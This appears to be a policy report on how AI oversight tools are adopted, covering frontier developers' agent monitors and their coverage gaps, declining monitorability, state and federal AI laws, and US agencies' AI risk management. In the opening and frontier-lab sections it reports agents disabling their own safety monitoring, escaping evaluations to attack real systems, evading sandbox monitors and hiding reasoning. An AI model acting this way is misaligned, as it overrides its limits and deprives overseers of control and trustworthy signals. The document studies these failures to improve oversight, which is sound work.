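*OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that if one of OpenAI's most capable research models reaches the internet, a system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. A separate system, Control Room, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. Output also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable. This is a sensible precaution because OpenAI has disclosed that some agents switched off the system monitoring them, as *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* (Moon, 2026) reports.

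The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitors that read records afterwards from controls that block an action. Such monitors can tolerate more false alarms, because a mistake wastes a reviewer's time without interrupting the agent, but they may find harm only after it has happened.

### How many flags people would have to read

Suppose a developer's agents run a million sessions a day, ten of which are seriously harmful. A monitor detects 90 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The formula used for aircraft warnings gives the share of its alarms that are true as only about 0.09 per cent. Reviewers would have to read about 10,000 false alarms a day to find nine harmful sessions.

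The table compares three ways to reduce the load, assuming each flag takes five minutes to review. It also assumes that raising the threshold cuts detection to 60 per cent, and that a second monitor, which rereads everything the first flags, keeps 90 per cent of the true alarms.

| Arrangement | Harmful sessions reaching people | False alarms reaching people | Share of alarms that are true | Full-time reviewers |
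|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 104 |
| One monitor, false alarm rate cut to 0.01% | 6 | 100 | 6% | 1 |
| Second monitor clears 99% of false alarms | 8 | 100 | 7% | 1 |
| Second monitor clears 90% of false alarms | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 11 |

Adding a good second monitor finds two more harmful sessions a day than raising the threshold, with about the same amount of human work. This advantage depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. If both flag the same harmless sessions, the result is closer to the last row.

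*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched old records for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or just under 2 per cent. Reviewing those at five minutes each would have taken nearly 400 people a year, so Claude reviewed them instead. It found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

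OpenAI also sends very few flags to people. Its March system had reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions, according to AINews, while LLMBase reports about 1,000 moderate alerts needing human review, many of them from deliberate tests. If there were 30 million sessions, that is one alert for every 30,000. No alert reached the highest severity level. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported themselves, which is encouraging, but we can't tell from this how many cases both the monitor and employees missed.

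Developers can have another model review the alerts, so they have not had to choose between raising the threshold and letting tired staff ignore the warnings. The prediction about false alarms left out this option. As originally worded, it would be wrong if reviewers kept investigating large numbers of mostly false alarms, and AI reviewers now do that. The prediction may still hold for human reviewers, but so few alerts reach them that it is hard to test.

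AI reviewers cost money and are not fully reliable. METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of computing, according to Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). That is around $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, though the total also covered analysing other files. METR acknowledged that it had relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. If a developer's reviewing models make systematic mistakes, it could have short review queues and still miss important sessions.

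### Coverage before and after the incidents

In March OpenAI said its monitor missed less than 0.1 per cent of traffic, mainly in custom or local set-ups. But it was not running on the evaluation from which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI says in its report, which Henry quotes, that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

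Both statements can be true, because a coverage figure depends on which work is counted. The March system covered standard internal coding work, but the agents escaped from an evaluation. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR later estimated that 99.2 per cent of internal traffic through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was eligible for monitoring. The estimate was only 75 to 94 per cent for agents that used OpenAI's stronger models through another internal channel. The unmonitored part can be the most dangerous, since the agents' task in a cybersecurity evaluation is to attack things.

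OpenAI's claim about the missed warning makes its own product look good, and nobody can rerun the incident to check it. If the claim is right, the company had a tool that worked but had not switched it on where it was needed most, and a shortage of money or evidence would not explain why.

The July incident led OpenAI to change its monitoring quickly. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that by 18 August the company required enhanced monitoring for advanced models that can use external tools, and aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses safeguard coverage in internal evaluations as part of its explanation of the incident. By November, OpenAI monitored all internal uses involving tools.

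Anthropic's incidents had a different cause. An outside company had built cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. Claude, which had been told it was in a simulation, attacked real systems. Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes to the company's containment and monitoring and new practices for outside evaluators.

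Anthropic had some monitoring in place before the July disclosures. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists automatic checks on employees' use of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and on proposed changes to its software. The August edition, which covers the period to 15 July, adds a section on monitoring during training and evaluations, so part of the expansion may also have come before the disclosures.

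Even so, the prediction that use would jump after incidents holds up well. OpenAI had a monitor before its incident but extended it to evaluations only afterwards, and both companies made large changes within about a month. But OpenAI was also preparing Astra, a model that might have reached its "critical" level of hacking ability, and might have extended the monitoring for that reason alone.

Outside review did not cause the first changes at either OpenAI or Anthropic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a test that revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, but OpenAI was already changing the system when the test began on 21 July. Anthropic announced its own changes while it was still planning an independent review by METR.

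But in August, while gathering material for METR's review, Anthropic staff found another set of transcripts involving internet access. Their first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had not covered this set, which contained a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Evidently, an outside reviewer can improve a company's monitoring by asking for a complete set of transcripts, even before reading any of them.

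Other outside reviews have been more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers working this way can find a bad argument in the report, but they cannot establish whether the monitors were running.

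Google DeepMind has a research partnership with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI says the work includes monitoring models' chains of thought. This is evidence that Google DeepMind is interested in monitoring, but it doesn't show how many of Google's own agents are monitored.

It is too early to judge the prediction about owners, because OpenAI and Anthropic both announced their monitoring systems less than two years ago. OpenAI has designated teams to review what its system flags. Anthropic has promised a risk report every three to six months, which gives someone a recurring reason to check that the monitors still work, but neither arrangement guarantees a budget.

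A lapse at Anthropic shows why someone needs to be responsible for checking that a tool is on everywhere it is meant to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a channel for contractors in which the company's misuse filters were inactive for eleven months. The filters were well tested, and the company had adopted them long before.

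### Monitors that work less well on newer models

A tool can also lose validity after an organisation adopts it, because each new AI model may be harder to monitor than the last. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on AISI's pre-release tests of models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

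One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only six-minute problems.

Newer models were also better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the researchers gave explicit instructions, the result does not show how often models leave subjects out of their reasoning in ordinary work.

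In another test, agents tried to escape a simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment) while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all its runs.

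An undetected escape takes skill at both escaping and avoiding notice. The newer model may have improved mainly at escaping, so the rise from 15 to 45 per cent does not mean that the monitor became three times worse. The test also used a model with its safeguards turned off and a monitor that had access to less information than OpenAI's does. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

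These results weaken the case for relying on an old validation, but they don't justify giving up monitoring. In a personal comment on an earlier AISI report, Taylor called present oversight "Not great, not terrible", since monitors usually catch models that deliberately misbehave, but he worried that today's conditions may be unusually easy. Sheahan found that more capable models made better judges, so monitors are improving too. The outcome depends on whether they improve faster than the agents they monitor, and AISI found no sign that the decline would reverse by itself.

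A developer should therefore test a monitor again with each new model, as hospitals should when a software supplier changes a sepsis model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes another difficulty. In 96 per cent of cases in one test, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test gives a monitor little to detect.

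### What laws and safety frameworks require

Most rules on frontier AI require developers to publish how they manage risk but let them choose which tools to use. The oldest documents of this kind are the companies' own safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can commit to strong safeguards in its framework, but it can also rewrite the framework.

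California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law does not require developers to monitor their AI agents, and the framework commits them only to the measures they chose to include.

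New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue. This is weak by the standard of earlier mandates, which worked best when breaking the law cost more than obeying it.

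Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether a monitor covers the systems the developer says it covers. Such a check would have been useful for OpenAI's evaluations before July or for Anthropic's contractor channel.

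Three major AI proposals were before Congress in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, despite its name, would mainly require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Evaluators inside a company could see whether a monitor was working, which they could not establish from a published framework.

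A court may act sooner, because in November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from test environments, and asked for an order requiring safeguards. If the state wins, a judge could order OpenAI to use particular protections, which SB 53 does not require. In Britain, AISI wants to develop technical standards with the companies and is "not seeking to mandate requirements" (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

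So far, none of these laws explains much of developers' monitoring. OpenAI announced its first system two months after SB 53 took effect, but the large extensions followed the July incidents. Anthropic's February report mentions SB 53 only to say that the company addresses such legal requirements in separate documents. When the New York and Illinois laws take effect, they will better test the second half of the prediction, that jumps in use will come around legal deadlines.

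### Pressure to release and concern among staff

Developers have strong commercial reasons to keep going when a monitor finds a problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2026, said the industry had put competition ahead of safety. It also reports that Anthropic had resumed tests in which its models attack live targets. In November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models.

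OpenAI has nevertheless accepted some significant delays. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. Earlier, it had withdrawn an internal model for more testing. An OpenAI employee quoted by the newsletter thezvi called that model "well loved" and said removing it had slowed the company's work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to thezvi.

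These delays came when public pressure was unusually high, so they don't show what OpenAI would do after two quiet years. Staff concern probably helped, since employees are among the few people who know what the monitors find. But staff have limited formal power. For example, OpenAI's employees can propose making an incident public, but an internal advisory group settles any disagreement.

The delays also count against another prediction, that developers will not let a test result alone block a release. In August OpenAI stopped work on Astra until it met stricter security controls, after tests suggested that the model might cross the "critical" threshold for hacking in the company's own framework. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The first case comes close to disproving the prediction, which would take a model held back because it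 crossed a limit set in advance. OpenAI resumed work on Astra after tightening its controls, and later released versions that it rated critical for hacking. The threshold still delayed the model and led OpenAI to add safeguards, a larger effect than the prediction allowed for.

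## AI oversight tools in government agencies

Government agencies rarely train frontier models, but they buy AI systems, use them on the public and test systems built by others. Their experience bears on two of the predictions: that oversight tools with a named owner and a budget will last while research teams' tools fall out of use, and that mandates will raise documented use faster than effective use.

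### DARPA's explanation tools

DARPA planned its explainable AI programme (XAI) in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of a toolkit that came out of it. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the aim as building AI systems that their users could understand and appropriately trust. The intended users were analysts who receive recommendations from an AI system and operators who supervise autonomous vehicles.

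Matt Turek, one of the programme's managers, reviewed its results in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. One tool, from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, explained an algorithm's diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing the radiologist similar images that the algorithm had learned from. Radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than the condition itself. They had evidently learned how the algorithm behaved, but that doesn't show they made better diagnoses. Another tool, from Carnegie Mellon University, helped people find "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to give wrong answers when a hidden trigger appears. As of September 2020, a person using this tool did better than the automated detectors alone.

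About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, 1,900 of them supervised by a researcher. Participants preferred AI systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved participants' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs them. Turek gives no overall figure for how much decisions improved.

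How much people like an AI's explanations is a poor guide to how useful those explanations are. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes an experiment in which popular explanation methods made participants more confident when matching conference papers to suitable reviewers. That extra confidence is harmful if the AI's suggestion is wrong. DARPA tested its explanation tools on people, which researchers in this field often fail to do, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*. DARPA's results justified using explanations for some difficult tasks, but operators would have been right to ignore them on easy ones.

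DARPA planned to finish its explainable AI tools first and find users afterwards. Its call for proposals, quoted in the forum post *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, promised a library of software that would be "available for further refinement and transition". The software company Kitware built the first version of this toolkit in a one-year follow-on project, and then won a $1.7 million Pentagon contract for AI testing software (Kitware). It won a second contract, for $2.2 million, in November 2024 (Kitware (2024)). *Xaitk-Saliency* explains that the toolkit produces saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an algorithm's decision (Hu, Tunison and colleagues).

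The toolkit outlived the research programme because the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office added it to a suite of testing tools and paid for its upkeep. This fits the prediction about owners. But its main users are now engineers who test AI, whereas DARPA had hoped to help the people who act on the AI's output. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* calls the toolkit an essential part of the suite, though Kitware built it and has an interest in saying so. It also describes continuing efforts to get more of the Pentagon to use the toolkit.

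### What Project Maven had

Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in military imagery, moved much faster. In CSIS's *The Past, Present, and Future of AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Will Roper recounts how he decided in late 2015, as head of the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, to test whether commercial image-recognition software could do the work of military analysts. He asked the Pentagon's investment committee for $50 million. The committee was sceptical because attempts at automatic target recognition had failed in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, but Bob Work, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved the request.

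Jack Shanahan, the general in charge of the Pentagon's intelligence and surveillance task force, wanted the software before the project had properly begun. In April 2017 Work signed a memo that turned the experiment into an operational programme, Maven, and analysts were using its first algorithms by the end of the year. Roper believes this was his office's fastest handover. At its peak Maven cost about $500 million a year, more than 200 times the value of Kitware's second contract.

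Maven had a sponsor with money and a future owner who was already convinced. It also helped analysts who had more video than they could watch. The explanation tools had no comparable owner at the start. They were also useful only to people who already worked with an AI system, and in 2017 few soldiers or intelligence analysts did. Demand for oversight tools may not develop until the systems they oversee are in common use.

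Roper started Maven, so he may overstate its success. Quick adoption also doesn't prove the software was accurate. Maven had strong sponsorship, but by Roper's account it later "hit the wall" because the armed forces lacked the networks and data systems it needed.

### What the civilian mandate requires

Civilian agencies are under a mandate to manage the risks of their own AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) mainly tells agencies to use more AI and cut bureaucracy, but it sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI. An AI use is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, health, safety or access to public services. It can be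 high-impact even if a person reviews each decision. For these uses, agencies must:

- test the system before using it, in a way that reflects real conditions;
- write an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who did not work on the system review it, and get a named person to sign for the risk;
- monitor the system for harm and for changes in performance;
- train and assess the people who operate it;
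- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer affected people a human review and an appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had met these requirements, and had to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet them. Small, temporary pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. The memorandum excludes national security systems, so it would not cover a system like Maven.

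### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, had 215 of these (GovExec, 2026). In the 2025 inventories, more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required information about risk controls. Some agencies filled in the gaps in April, so the share still incomplete after the deadline was probably lower.

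FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when its reporters asked 28 agencies about their progress.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported that it had met every requirement, with one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 systems in operation and took four others out of operation |
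| NASA | Reported safeguards for its one high-impact use, but had not finished the independent review |
| State | Retired one use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its operating high-impact systems as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one system; another did not yet meet every requirement |
| Commerce, Health, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Had not published an updated inventory |

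The burst of activity around 3 April fits the prediction that use jumps at legal deadlines. Many of the requirements resembled those in a March 2024 Biden administration memorandum, so agencies had effectively had two years to prepare.

Hardly any agency used a waiver. Changing a system's classification is easier than getting a waiver, because an official only has to give the chief AI officer written reasons, which OMB sees on request. Nobody has to renew the decision each year. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 uses that agencies decided were not high-impact, though they fell into categories OMB presumes are. Brookings found that agencies downgraded 32 uses in 2025 that they had classed as risky in 2024, including nine in Justice Department law enforcement. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the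 principal basis for a decision.

Some of these decisions were surely right, since a general writing assistant at a national laboratory does not usually determine anyone's rights. But "principal basis" is hard to apply when software advises a person who then decides. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

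### What the inspectors found

Agencies' AI inventories show only what the agencies report, but inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US departments, can examine what the agencies have done. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) provides the clearest example. The Department of Agriculture had appointed a chief AI officer and published a compliance plan, an AI strategy and an inventory, but it had not updated its policies, written a policy for generative AI or put the minimum risk practices in place. The inspectors selected eight potentially high-impact uses and found that the department had not carried out or documented the required reviews.

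The department had also neglected an older rule, in place since 2014, that a senior official must authorise every computer system before anyone uses it. 73 of its 82 AI uses had no authorisation. The inspectors concluded that the department had prioritised adopting AI over controlling it. The department agreed to all four of their recommendations.

Veterans Affairs is a more troubling case because its AI inventory looked complete. The HIPAA Journal's *VA OIG Identifies Lack of Oversight of VA GenAI Chat Tools* reports that more than 15,000 of the department's staff were using two general-purpose chatbots. Clinicians used them to help write patients' records, but the department had not classed either as high-impact, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). The safeguards the department documented for 90 other systems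 therefore did not apply to these tools.

FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* adds that the department could not identify which records staff had written with AI, so it could not check them for errors. A separate pilot tool for drafting clinical notes did have a way to collect feedback and detect patterns of mistakes. The department's AI leaders had prioritized quick access over safeguards they considered impractical, which the inspectors linked to the same memorandum's instruction to reduce bureaucracy. VA OIG (2026) also found that two offices had coordinated AI for health care in 2025 without a formal agreement on how to govern it jointly.

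Smaller gaps turned up elsewhere:

- The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, although the law required one (MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*). In September 2026 its inspector general called for an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).
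- The Internal Revenue Service had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research (GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Its inspector general found inconsistent records of data-quality checks on high-impact models (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*) and some uses whose risks the agency had not yet assessed (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*).

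Inspectors look for faults, so their reports are not a representative sample of agencies. The reports still support the prediction about mandates, since the Department of Agriculture published documents first and its practices lagged behind. The mandate also had some practical effects. The Department of Veterans Affairs took four systems out of operation, and the Department of Labor paused or ended uses that did not meet requirements.

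Lack of staff and money probably explains part of the lag. Brookings counted only 160 federal listings since the start of 2025 for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. The Department of Labor, one of the few agencies to report full compliance, requested $8.0 million for AI in 2027, partly to meet the high-impact standards (GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*). Greenhalgh and colleagues found in health care that a mandate can make an organisation want to comply without giving it the ability to do so.

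### When the human overseer defers to the machine

An agency can meet the requirement for human oversight and still get little protection from it if the people overseeing the system show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows the system's wrong advice. The British Post Office made the second kind of error. Its faulty accounting software, which was not AI, showed money missing from branches, and 736 branch managers were wrongly prosecuted because officials believed the software over them.

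An inventory would list human oversight whether an official studies every AI recommendation or only one in ten, but the number of errors caught could differ greatly. Suppose an AI system recommends decisions on 10,000 benefit claims and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. An official who studies every claim and spots 80 per cent of the errors leaves 100 wrong decisions. An equally skilled official who studies one claim in ten and accepts the rest leaves 460, only 40 fewer than with no human review.

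General distrust of machines is not enough to prevent accidents. Kahn and colleagues contrast the US Army's Patriot missile system, where the organisation leaned towards trusting the automation, with the Navy's Aegis, where it leaned towards trusting people. Both approaches led to accidents, including that of the Aegis ship *Vincennes*, whose crew misread correct data. Overseers need to know when the system is likely to be wrong, and DARPA found that explanations help most in those cases.

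An agency could measure automation bias directly by slipping in cases where it knows the AI's recommendation is wrong and counting how many errors staff catch. Airlines can test pilots' responses to ground-proximity alarms in much the same way. M-25-21 requires agencies to assess the people who operate high-impact AI, but it does not require this kind of test. Without one, neither the agency nor its inspectors can know how much protection human reviewers provide.

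### The British and American testing bodies

Britain and the United States also have government bodies that test companies' models. The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, both began as AI safety institutes in 2023 and changed their names in 2025. AISI is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million for 2024.

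Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have depended on companies' cooperation for early access to closed models. AISI has tested many models before release. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. It can test models with downloadable weights without anyone's permission, as it did with several from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025.

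AISI's most widely used tool is Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models, which it released in 2024. The American institute adapted a test of whether attackers can hijack AI agents to run on Inspect, and METR began moving to Inspect from its own software. Inspect saves testers work, and it has an owner with a budget to maintain it. AISI and the American institute have also each survived a change of government, which fits the prediction about owners, though three years is a short history.

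In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Access soon looked less voluntary. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

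These episodes show that the US government can delay a model, a power AISI does not have, but not that test results drove the decisions. In early November 2026, five months after the order, the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, outsiders cannot check which tests the government runs or what result would lead it to delay a model.
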